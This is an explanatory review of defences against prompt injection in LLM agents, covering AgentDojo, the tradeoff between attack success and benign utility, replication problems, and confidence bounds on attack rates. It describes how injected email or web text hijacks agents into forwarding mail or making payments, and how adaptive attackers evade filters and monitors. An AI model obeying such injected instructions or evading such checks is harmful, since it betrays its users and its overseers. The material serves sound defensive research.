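# Replicating defences against prompt injection before AI agents rely on them

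## Prompt injection, the defences against it, and what it means to repeat a result

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what should follow the text it has received. The attacker places instructions in material that the model will process, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. The attack matters more now that companies connect language models to mailboxes, browsers and bank accounts, where a hijacked model can send messages or move money. Researchers have proposed many defences, but none has solved the problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, collected 41 papers on defences up to October 2025. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported from a security conference in June 2026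 that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

The team that builds a defence is usually the first to report how well it works. Anyone who wants to rely on the defence has to decide how strong that evidence is and what a second team would have to do to confirm the result.

### How an instruction in an email reaches an agent

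An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Wang and colleagues describe its work as a loop. The agent receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch background documents from a database, and may reason in writing about what to do next. It then produces a tool call, which is the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the running text from which the model makes its next prediction. The loop continues until the agent finishes the task.

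Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. The assistant calls the mailbox tool and gets five messages back. One of them, from a stranger, asks any AI assistant that reads it to end its summary with a remark about the weather. If the summary ends that way, the injection has worked. This remark is harmless, but an attacker could use the same method to request that the whole mailbox be forwarded, and an agent with a tool for sending mail could comply. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts the instruction in something the assistant will later read instead of typing it into the assistant.

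Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database executes it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the same fix does not work for prompt injection. A developer can send a database the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. This separation isn't possible with a language model, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all enter one sequence, and the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the whole sequence.

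Developers label the parts with role tags, which mark one stretch of text as the user's and another as a tool's output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes these tags as the intended defence. According to the paper, the model can still misperceive the role of a text and give a web page the authority of a user's request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as developers can eliminate SQL injection. Even without a guarantee, developers can make the confusion rarer or limit the damage when it happens, and existing defences try to do one or the other.

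### Four families of defence

The literature sorts defences in several ways. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses six technical categories, while Wang and colleagues use three levels. Sorting defences by what they change is most useful for someone planning a test, and it gives four families.

Prompting defences change the text that the model receives. Spotlighting, for example, marks or transforms outside content so that the model can more easily distinguish it from instructions. Such methods are easy to add and need no access to the model's internals, but they work only if the model does not follow instructions in the marked content.

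A developer can also train the model itself to resist injections. SecAlign does so with sets of three texts: an input that contains an injection, a desirable response that follows the user, and an undesirable response that follows the injection. Training pushes the model towards the desirable response. The benefit may not carry over fully to agents. When Ji and colleagues tested a version of SecAlign released by Meta, it did relatively poorly on three agent benchmarks. They suggest that its training data came mainly from document question-answering and included no specialised examples of injections in tool results.

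Detectors screen the text a model reads without changing the model itself. PromptArmor asks an additional language model whether outside text contains an injection. If the answer is yes, this kind of detector either halts the agent or removes the suspect passage. Simpler filters look for known phrases, but David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

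Out-of-band enforcement uses fixed rules outside the model to permit or refuse its actions. Progent checks each tool call the agent proposes against a policy stating which tools it may use and with which values. Under a rule that forbids sending mail during a summary, the assistant in the example could not forward the mailbox, even if the stranger's email had fully misled it. It could still add the remark about the weather, because writing the summary is permitted. David C recommends safeguards of this general kind over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

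Progent's protection depends on how well its policies are written. In tests by Ji and colleagues on AgentDojo, the public test bed described below, Progent stopped every attack with hand-written policies, but 2.72% of attacks got through when a language model generated the policies. Ji and colleagues note that the hand-written policies incorporated substantial prior knowledge, so the perfect score reflects the policy writer's skill and preparation as well as the software.

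### Three figures that belong together

Reports on defences use three main figures. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes with the defence on and no attack present. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs or actions that the defence flags or blocks. The following table gives invented values for five agents.

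| Invented agent | Attack success rate | Benign utility | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capable model, no defence | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Agent that refuses every request | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Weak model, no defence | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| Capable model, broad filter | 2% | 45% | 30% |
| Capable model, narrow filter | 6% | 77% | 3% |

Ranking by attack success rate alone would favour the agent that refuses everything, because it never carries out any task. The weak model would come second, despite having no defence, because it isn't capable enough to complete the attacker's task or most of the user's. Benign utility alone would favour the capable model without a defence, and so would the false-positive rate, because there is no defence to raise false alarms. Most users would probably want the narrow filter, although it doesn't come first in any column. Whether its 6% attack success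 rate is tolerable depends on what the agent has access to.

A filter with a low false-positive rate can still greatly reduce benign utility, partly because the false-positive rate is counted per tool result and benign utility is counted per task. Suppose the narrow filter wrongly flags 3% of harmless tool results and aborts the task at the first flag. If the errors are independent, a task that needs ten tool results has a chance of 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, of being aborted unnecessarily.

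The other reason is that the harm a false alarm does depends on what the defence does next. Task Shield, which checks whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, had a very high false-positive rate in the tests by Ji and colleagues. Yet the agent completed 83.5% of ordinary tasks with Task Shield, compared with 80.4% without it. When Task Shield flags an action, it prompts the agent to correct its course, so a mistaken flag seldom ends the task.

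### AgentDojo

Many of these figures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a shared environment for testing attacks and defences. It simulates four settings in which an agent might work: an office suite with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own tools and invented data, and the agent's actions change that data as they would in a real account.

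A user task is an ordinary request, such as counting the appointments on a certain day. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as a payment to an outside account. AgentDojo plants the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email or on a web page. Each test case pairs a user task with an injection task from the same setting. The first release had 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks for the office suite, 21 and 5 for Slack, 20 and 7 for travel, and 16 and 9 for banking. Using every possible pair within each setting gives 629 cases in total.

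After each run, one short program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it met the attacker's goal, for example by looking for the payment in the simulated account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed checks over a language-model judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

In the early results, Command R+ resembled the weak model in the table. Attacks on it succeeded in 0.95% of cases, compared with 47.69% for GPT-4o, but it completed only about 25% of ordinary tasks, compared with GPT-4o's 69%. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when they try to follow the injected instructions. IsolateGPT, which has one model draw up a plan and separate models carry out the steps, resembles the broad filter. Ji and colleagues measured an average attack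 success rate of 0.52% for it on AgentDojo, but its benign utility was 37%, compared with 80% for the undefended agent.

AgentDojo also reports utility under attack, the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly despite the injection and without any malicious side effect. This figure can reveal a loss of usefulness that benign utility doesn't measure. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PromptGuard, a detector that discards every email or document it flags, including any information the agent needed. Under one attack on a small model, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' proposed defence, but the agent completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

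The fixed checks can miss attacks that partly succeed. One injected goal in the travel setting requires the agent to book an expensive hotel and also to email the user's personal details to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues recorded a success rate of 0% for it, though the agent often did one of the two. An attack that only leaked the details would still harm the user, but the check would count it as a failure. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that all-or-nothing checks can understate the attack success rate.

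They also object to the choice of tasks. They argue that in AgentDojo and four other benchmarks, the user's request alone determines what the agent should do, whereas real users often ask an agent to act on what it finds, for instance to follow the set-up instructions in a file. By their count, 34 of the 41 defences cannot support such work. A test without such tasks therefore understates how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness. On their own benchmark, which consists of such tasks, Progent's benign utility fell below 30%, whereas Ji and colleagues had measured about 72% on AgentDojo. The two teams used different models, so the tasks may not account for the whole gap.

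AgentDojo is still widely used. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applies it to 13 models from six providers. The benchmark has also grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts it at over 900 task pairs. Two papers that report an attack success rate "on AgentDojo" may therefore have used different test cases.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

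The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results have held up, and it distinguishes between repeating, reproducing and replicating a result. Under ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, a result is repeatable if researchers can reliably obtain their own result again. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a reproduced result as one that an independent group obtains with the original authors' artifacts, meaning their code, data and settings. A replicated result is one that an independent group obtains with artifacts it developed completely independently. Older papers may use "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round, because ACM swapped their meanings in 2020 to match usage in other sciences.

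Reproducing a result for a defence against prompt injection would mean running the original team's code on the same model against the same attacks and getting the same figures within the stated precision. AgentDojo makes part of this easy because Debenedetti and colleagues published every model output and a notebook that regenerates their tables. They put the cost of running all 629 attack cases on GPT-4o at about US$35. In a replication, a second team would build the defence from its description and test it in its own set-up. A team that uses the original code with its own models and test cases falls between ACM's definitions, but replication is the closer term because the experimental set-up has changed.

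Reproduction can catch a coding error or a lucky run, and replication can reveal that a result depended on one model or one set of tasks, but neither necessarily tests a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. For example, suppose a filter deletes every sentence containing the word "assistant" from incoming email, and all 600 attacks in the test use that word. The attack success rate is zero. A second team gets the same result by running the same code, as does a third that rebuilds the filter and writes new office tasks but takes its attacks from the same public collection. An attacker who has read the paper can still get past the filter by leaving the word out.

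Security researchers therefore distinguish static tests, which use a fixed set of attacks written without regard to the defence, from adaptive tests, which use attacks designed or tuned against that defence. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo to accept new attacks because, they argue, it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops a given attack but is still not robust.

There is still a case for static tests. Ji and colleagues base their main comparison on attack templates because they think real attackers usually have little computing power and know little about the system they are attacking. Later in the paper, they judge that high scores on static benchmarks probably overestimate robustness. The two positions are compatible if the first describes today's typical attacker and the second describes what a defence can withstand. But the first becomes harder to defend as a defence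 spreads, because attackers have more reason to study a popular product and can practise on a copy of it. David C expects attackers to refine their attempts and advises operators to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* reports that human testers and adaptive attacks routinely approach a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

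Adaptive attacks vary widely in effort, however. AgentDojo's simplest adaptive attack tries four ready-made texts on each case and counts a success if any of them works, which takes no knowledge of the defence. In the study that Help Net Security describes, the attackers kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries. A person who has read the defence's source code may find a weakness that neither procedure would reach. An adaptive attack success rate therefore means little unless it is reported with what the attackers knew and how many attempts they had.

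## How defences are reported, and why other teams seldom repeat them

Two teams have systematically reviewed the research on defences. Wang and colleagues covered 41 papers, and Ji and colleagues covered 26 defences for agents, most of which also appear among the 41. Neither team's table of defences shows how each defence was tested, so there is no count of how many had an adaptive test or ran on a shared benchmark. Both teams instead judge testing practice in general, and they largely agree.

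Most researchers test their defences against attack templates, which are fixed wordings with a gap for the attacker's goal. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed use automated search to generate attacks, while researchers still test defences mainly against hand-written templates. They think this reliance on templates creates a "false sense of security". All five benchmarks in their review, including AgentDojo, come with template attacks. A team can therefore test its defence on a respected benchmark without facing any attack tuned against that defence.

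Ji and colleagues add that many authors test only in static, simulated environments and overlook false alarms and running costs. They also found that earlier evaluations used inconsistent model configurations, so two papers' figures may differ because of the models rather than the defences.

According to Wang and colleagues' table, just over half of the 41 papers have public code. These include ten of the 16 on defences that check or restrict an agent's actions, but only three of the 11 on detectors. Benzel (2023) points out in *Security and Privacy Research Artifacts* that without code, other researchers must rebuild the earlier work. This is tedious and error-prone, and a comparison using different data may not be fair.

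Some authors do much better than most. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested their detector on all 629 AgentDojo cases, named the models and reduced random variation in the models' output as far as the settings allow. They counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of four attacks succeeded, which is stricter than averaging the four. The attack success rate fell from 54.53% without a defence to zero with GPT-4.1 as the detector. They also tried adaptive attacks and checked whether GPT-4.1 had memorised the benchmark. But they chose the adaptive attacks themselves, and Wang and colleagues list no public code for the detector.

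Nobody appears to have published a count of replications in this field, so the belief that they are rare rests on indirect evidence. Ji and colleagues, for example, remark that many defences lack comprehensive evaluation. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a preliminary study that has not been peer reviewed, similarly notes that earlier overviews list mechanisms and gaps but include no standardised, independent adaptive test of defences that act on an agent's actions.

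### Six defences for the Model Context Protocol

A few papers show why their figures are hard to compare. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in late 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, compared the published reports on six MCP defences without running the defences themselves. They also developed a seventh, CASCADE, which the same paper audits. They checked every entry in their comparison against the full text of the original paper, because several figures in circulation did not match their sources.

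| Defence | Test material | False-positive rate of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Three hardening controls (Siameh and colleagues) | 15 MCP servers | Not reported |
| MCPShield | 76 malicious servers, six models | 2.35% to 29.41%, depending on the model |
| MCP Guardian | One server, scenario tests | Not reported |
| MINDGUARD | MCPTox attack cases, harmless cases from ToolACE | 0.9% at a strict threshold, 38.9% at a permissive one |
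| Layered defence (Jamshidi and colleagues) | Over 1,800 runs on synthetic data | 3% to 10%, depending on the model; 21.6% with every measure on |
| MCP-Guard | 5,258 of 70,448 generated samples | Not reported |

Each team used its own test material, and only three gave a usable false-positive rate. Those three rates can't be compared directly, because one depends on the threshold, another on the model and the third on which protective measures are switched on. Jamshidi and colleagues gave the fullest account of how much their defence hindered ordinary users. With every measure on, their agent completed 78.4% of tasks, down from 93.5%.

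The teams also used different decision rules for scoring a defence's output as right or wrong. Suppose a defence can allow a message, block it or refer it to a person, and that out of 100 harmless messages it blocks two and refers ten. Its false-positive rate is 2% if only blocks count as errors and 12% if referrals count too. Authors rarely state which rule they used, according to Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, whose audit of CASCADE deals partly with this choice.

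The three hardening controls show the widest gap between a headline figure and the results behind it. According to the abstract, they reduce successful exploits by up to 94%, but the corresponding table gives average reductions of 37.2%, 47.5% and 51.3%. Both could be true if 94% was the best single case, but a reader who saw only the abstract would expect about twice the protection that the best control gave on average. The paper also gives false-positive rates of 2% to 6%, but these are for the tool the team used to carry out its attacks, not for the defence.

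Six papers on one protocol are a small sample, and the reviewers who compared them have a competing system. But anyone can check the comparison against the papers. It shows gaps in what the papers report, which does not mean that any of the six defences works badly.

### Obstacles that researchers have counted

The best measurements of missing and broken code come from computer security more broadly. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 744 papers that used machine learning and appeared at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. About 60% came without code for their experiments. The team tried to run the code for the rest, allowing up to an hour for set-up and repairs, and 56% of it did not work, which left fewer than one paper in five with code that ran.

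*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (2025), a later study by the same group, found code or data for 579 of 2,009 papers from four conferences. About 10% of all the papers had code that ran, and 3.9% gave results within 10% of the published figures. Most of the papers offered nothing to try, and some of the code might have run with more time or with special hardware that the team could not obtain, so 3.9% is not the success rate of attempts to reproduce a result. The team also found 56 broken links to code, more than half of them to repositories from the previous four years.

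*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) covers 104 papers from a neighbouring field, the use of language models and agents to confirm software vulnerabilities. Chen could access code or data for 59 of them. When he ran the material for 18 papers, ten completed their declared workflow, and one more did so after repairs to the computing environment. In 58 of 102 test cases, the vulnerability identifier inside the script differed from the one on its folder. Such a script can run to the end without providing any evidence about the vulnerability named on the folder.

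These percentages come from different samples and use different definitions of success, so they do not show a trend. Chen found reachable material for 57% of papers, which is close to the share of prompt injection defences with public code. Wang and colleagues did not set out to measure how much of the code for those defences still runs.

Working code isn't enough to repeat a test if the model it used is no longer available. Researchers reach a closed model through its maker's service, and the maker can change or withdraw it. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) reports that only five of 69 studies using such models were fit for reproduction. Two of the five proved partly reproducible and the other three not at all. Withdrawn models were a major cause of failure.

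Some articles also left out information that their authors could easily have given. Eight of the 85 articles in the same study did not name the model, and 35 came without code or data. Of 18 articles that at first seemed suitable for reproduction, ten did not give the exact model version. *Reproducibility Requires Consolidated Artifacts* (Fostiropoulos, Brown and Itti, 2023) also lists missing details, such as training settings, as a possible cause of failed replications in machine learning.

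A defence can produce different results with a different model even if nobody has made a mistake. When PromptArmor used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4.1 as the detector, its attack success rate rose from zero to 6.84% and its false-positive rate rose from 0.56% to 11.24%. If the original model were no longer available, a second team would have to use another and could not tell how much of any difference in results came from the substitution. MINDGUARD is even harder to repeat on a closed model because it reads the model's attention values, which companies selling access to closed models do not normally provide. These are internal numbers showing how strongly the model links each part of a text to the others.

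### Explanations that nobody has measured

Researchers often say that repeating other people's work brings little credit. Olszewski and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their field often values such work less than new findings, partly because people assume it takes less time or money. Their own study took an estimated eight person-years and well over 10,000 hours of computing. By 2025 they could name only two earlier large reproducibility studies in security, one of them their own. That scarcity is consistent with replication bringing little credit, but it does not test the explanation because it doesn't show how reviewers or employers judge replications.

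Some conference organisers have tried to change the incentives. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes a programme that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced in 2019. The programme combined a policy on submitting code, a checklist for authors and a challenge that invited the research community to reproduce papers. The policy and checklist made it easier to repeat someone else's work, but only the challenge gave people a reason to do so.

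The price of model use is probably a minor obstacle to replicating simple defences and a larger one for some others. Ji and colleagues measured an average of about 8,000 tokens per ordinary task without a defence and about 501,000 with Task Shield, which calls additional models at each step. Running a full set of AgentDojo attack cases on an undefended GPT-4o agent costs US$35. If the price rose in proportion to those token counts, the same run with Task Shield would cost more than US$2,000. Wang and colleagues, using a smaller model and different tasks, found that Task Shield used less than three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. These estimates are too far apart for a team to budget a replication from them. Wang and colleagues also say they chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it was cheap, so price affects which models researchers test.

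An adaptive test also takes more labour. In one experiment, Ji and colleagues adapted AgentDojo's attacks to the tools that each user's request was likely to involve, producing 949 altered attacks. AgentDojo's fixed checks no longer worked, because an attack that leaks data through a shared file leaves different traces from one that sends an email. Writing 949 new checks by hand would have taken too long, so the team had a language model judge the outcomes, although a model, unlike a fixed check, can itself be hijacked.

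*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attack study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, gives another reason why adaptive tests are hard. Good attacks are often specific to one defence, and human experts still often do better than automated methods, so testing a defence well often takes expertise that doesn't come with the code.

Both systematic reviews cover research papers, so they provide little information about defences that exist only inside commercial products. An outsider may be able to send test cases to such a product, but cannot reproduce the vendor's figures without its code and settings, and may not notice if the vendor changes the product between tests. How often this prevents replication is unknown. Research papers can also leave out details needed to replicate a defence. One of the three hardening controls in the MCP comparison is a "prompt shield" that supposedly evaluates the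 meaning of a prompt, but the paper does not specify a model, a classifier or a set of rules for it.

The field may also be moving too fast for replication to keep up. Roughly four in five of the defence papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed are dated 2025 in the review's bibliography, and the search for papers ended that October, so other teams had had little time to repeat most of them. In the table by Ji and colleagues, 14 of the 26 defences appear only as preprints (papers made public before peer review), and the same was true of five of the six MCP defences. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), also a review, lists among its limitations that the field "evolves faster than publication cycles".

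Errors in preprints can spread before their authors correct them. In an early version of their paper, Jamshidi and colleagues listed figures of 91.3%, 97.3% and 95.0% under a false-positive heading. They had entered the share of harmless requests that the defence let through instead of the share it blocked, and they later corrected the table. In the first preprint on CASCADE, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş mistakenly presented the results of one component as those of the whole system. Anyone who quotes a preprint without its version number risks repeating a figure that its authors have withdrawn.

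### What artifact evaluation checks

Many security conferences now have committees that examine the code and data behind a paper, which researchers call its artifacts. Authors can usually submit them once the conference has accepted the paper. Under the ACM scheme, a paper earns one badge if its artifacts are available online and a second if they are functional, meaning documented, consistent with the paper, complete and able to run. It earns the highest badge if independent evaluators reproduce its claims.

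The evidence that committees help is mixed. In their 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the availability of code after leading security conferences began to introduce committees in 2020, but artifacts that had passed through a committee worked more often than others. The 2025 study compared ACSAC and WiSec, which had committees, with two conferences that did not. At ACSAC, authors submitted over 90% of their artifacts for evaluation, and evaluated artifacts were more likely to run. Artifacts at WiSec did about as well as those at the conferences without committees. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), however, credits the badges with making code sharing more common. Participation is voluntary, so authors with tidy code may be the most likely to apply, which could explain part of the difference between evaluated artifacts and the rest.

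A badge also covers less than its name may suggest. Committees confirm that the code yields the published result, but Olszewski and colleagues warn that an error in the code will yield the same wrong result for everyone who runs it. The invented filter that deletes every sentence containing the word "assistant" could earn all three badges, because peer reviewers, not committees, judge whether the attacks were a fair test. Those reviewers may never run the code, and committees do not advise them on publication.

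Badges do not guarantee that a second team can adapt the code, which it would need to do to test a defence on a newer model or against new attacks. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined 97 artifacts that held the highest badge at two conferences. The study found significant room for improvement, according to *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (2026), an article from the Information Sciences Institute in California.

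### Shared test material and attack studies

Defences can also get outside scrutiny without a formal replication, and researchers on prompt injection have some advantages over those in other fields. Much of their code is public, and a new team can use AgentDojo's simulated office suite and bank instead of building its own. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) adds a public dataset from a challenge in which people attacked email defences, saw whether they had succeeded and tried again. These attacks were adapted only to the defences in the challenge, so a team that runs them on a new defence is carrying out a static test.

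Studies of attacks come closer to a replication, because researchers who want to break a published defence must first get it, or their own version of it, working. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two such studies. Zhan and colleagues attacked eight defences against indirect prompt injection and succeeded more than half the time against each one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences, some of them against other kinds of misuse, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports success rates above 90%. Such results are more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a defence than confirmation that the original static test gives the same result again.

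An attack study does not need to measure benign utility or false alarms, so the original report's results on these may remain unchecked. If the attackers had to rebuild the defence from its description, a successful attack may exploit a mistake in their version. Attack studies also cover only some defences. Wang and colleagues classify five of the 37 attack papers as mainly aiming to bypass a defence. The true number is somewhat higher, since they list the study by Zhan and colleagues under a different goal.

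Defences that are easy to run are more likely to receive this scrutiny, partly because outsiders can test them. *The Attacker Moves Second* urges authors to release defences in a simple form that people can query by hand. Releasing a defence this way makes it more likely that someone will publish a successful attack on it. If no outsider can run a defence, its original score may stand for years. The lack of a published attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is strong, unless other people have been able to try attacking it.

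## What a measured attack success rate can show

Even if every attack in a test of a defence fails, the true attack success rate may be above zero, because a test can easily miss a weakness that shows up once in several hundred attempts. Testers can calculate a plausible upper limit on the true rate if the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks the defence will face. Tests of agents often fail to meet one or both conditions.

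### When no attack succeeds

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose a test makes n independent attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising it would be to see no successes at all. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper confidence bound. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

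p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A shortcut is 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so np is about 3.

The bound is the highest attack success rate that a perfect score does not rule out. It is about 0.42% for 720 independent attempts and about 4.1% for 72. A perfect score over 720 attempts is therefore compatible with a defence that lets through one attack in 240, though the true rate may be far lower.

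*NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, tested a defence called a policy gate, which allowed no unsafe action in 240 attack scenarios. The paper gives an upper bound of 1.58%, compared with 1.24% from the formula above. The paper's figure is higher because it is the upper end of a two-sided interval and was calculated with Wilson's method, which many researchers prefer for small samples. The paper presents it as an estimate for the evaluated sample of attacks, not for attacks in general.

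### Ten runs of one scenario

A test can reach 720 attempts by running 720 scenarios once each or, as one vendor-funded test did, by running 72 scenarios ten times each. The second approach provides less evidence about new scenarios. If each scenario always ends the same way, nine of its ten runs add no information, and n should be 72.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. Let m be the number of runs per scenario, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario. At ρ = 0, the result of one run provides no information about the next beyond the overall rate. At ρ = 1, all runs of a scenario have the same outcome. Correlation makes the measured average less precise, multiplying its variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, because each run overlaps in this way with m − 1 others. An independent sample with the same precision would have only n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) attempts, which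 is the effective sample size. For 72 scenarios with ten runs each and no successes, putting this number into the formula for the bound gives:

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Approximate upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.79% |
| 0.25 | 222 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

A test with no successes can't show which row applies. Every outcome is the same, so the data can't show whether runs of the same scenario are more alike than runs of different scenarios. Without other evidence about ρ, the cautious choice is to count scenarios and use 4.1%.

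Repeated runs of the same case are likely to be highly correlated when researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable next token almost every time. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which three models judged 150 cases five times each at this setting. That makes 2,250 calls but only 150 different cases.

Repeated runs also help detect attacks that succeed only some of the time. If an attack on a particular scenario works one time in ten, a single run will probably miss it, while ten runs have a 65% chance of catching it. Repeats therefore show how reliable the defence is on the chosen scenarios, but researchers need new scenarios to learn how far the result extends.

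Correlation also matters when some attacks succeed. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested a monitor with fixed rules, placed between an agent and its tools. The monitor permitted only the actions that each of 13 tasks required, and each task was attacked 12 times. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, 12 of the 156 attacks succeeded, or 7.7%. These were all 12 attacks on one task, in which the attacker wanted a false status report. The monitor could check that the agent was allowed to write a report, but not whether the report was true.

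If the 156 attacks were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would be 4% to 13%. Aljumaily and colleagues also calculated an interval of 0% to 23%, which allows for the choice of tasks. The wider interval is more informative for anyone who plans to use the monitor on other tasks, because the evidence comes from 13 tasks and every failure occurred on one of them.

### Attackers who try again

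An attacker who fails can often try again by sending another email or editing the web page. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, an outside re-run of Progent, reports an average attack success rate of 4.2%. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts.

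The same 4.2% could also mean that attacks always succeed on 4.2% of tasks and always fail on the rest. In that case, the attacker still succeeds on only 4.2% of tasks after 25 attempts or 25,000. Readers can't tell which case applies if a report gives only the average.

The monitor in the study by Aljumaily and colleagues is an example of the second pattern. Given its 7.7% attack success rate, the formula for independent attempts would predict a rate of 55% after ten attempts. The team also calculated success separately for each task from its measured rate, assuming that repeated attempts on the same task are independent. The rate was then 8% after one, three or ten attempts. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which did not always follow the injected instruction, the rate calculated this way for the best type of attack rose from 4% to 8% over ten attempts. It could not go higher because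 the monitor was vulnerable on only one task in 13.

The same paper includes a small direct measurement of dependence between attempts. The team gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a summarisation task with an injected tool call and ran each prompt twice. The outcomes had a dispersion ratio of 1.24, where 1 means full independence, and the team describes them as close to independent. If the ratio corresponds to 1 + (m − 1)ρ in the effective sample size formula, ρ is about 0.24. A ρ of that size makes little difference with two runs per prompt, but with ten it would reduce 720 attempts to an effective sample of about 230.

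The practical effect depends on how strong the attack already is. Aljumaily and colleagues estimated that the most successful type of injection, which worked about half the time, had a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. When the same prompt was sent ten times, the figure was 93.6%. The measurement covers one small model and one kind of task, with no monitor. The team also did not keep the raw outputs and reconstructed some of the counts from printed percentages, so nobody can recompute the result from the original samples. The 0.24 is not a safe estimate for a larger model or another defence.

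Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model from the AI company Anthropic, suggest a mixture of the two patterns. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* notes that adaptive attacks on the model in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts with a constant success rate would give 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The figures fit quite well if 63% of the scenarios are vulnerable, with a success rate of about 7.5% per attempt, and attacks never succeed in the rest, which would give 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Other mixtures could fit too, and the attacks may have improved from one attempt to the next, so this does not prove that 37% of the scenarios were safe.

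*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, therefore recommends that researchers choose the number of attempts in advance, report success both per attempt and cumulatively, and explain how different the attempts were and whether testing stopped at the first success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which concerns users' attempts to make a model ignore its own safety rules, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. The paper also found that repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a language model judged whether the answers met the harmful request.

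### Random attacks and chosen attacks

A confidence bound applies to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, but an attacker has no reason to draw attacks at random. Suppose that one unusual kind of wording always gets past a defence and makes up 0.1% of the attacks from which a tester samples. A random sample of 720 attacks has a 49% chance of missing it. The resulting bound of 0.42% would be correct for randomly drawn attacks, but an attacker who discovered the wording would succeed every time. If the tester's collection does not contain the wording, no sample from it, however large, will reveal the problem.

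Even in a small collection of attacks, the best type can succeed far more often than the average. When Aljumaily and colleagues tried six types of injection on Qwen2.5-1.5B without a defence, 20 of 144 attempts (14%) succeeded. The best type succeeded in 12 of 24 attempts (50%), and one type never succeeded. An attacker who tried each type a few times and kept the best one would succeed closer to 50% of the time than 14%.

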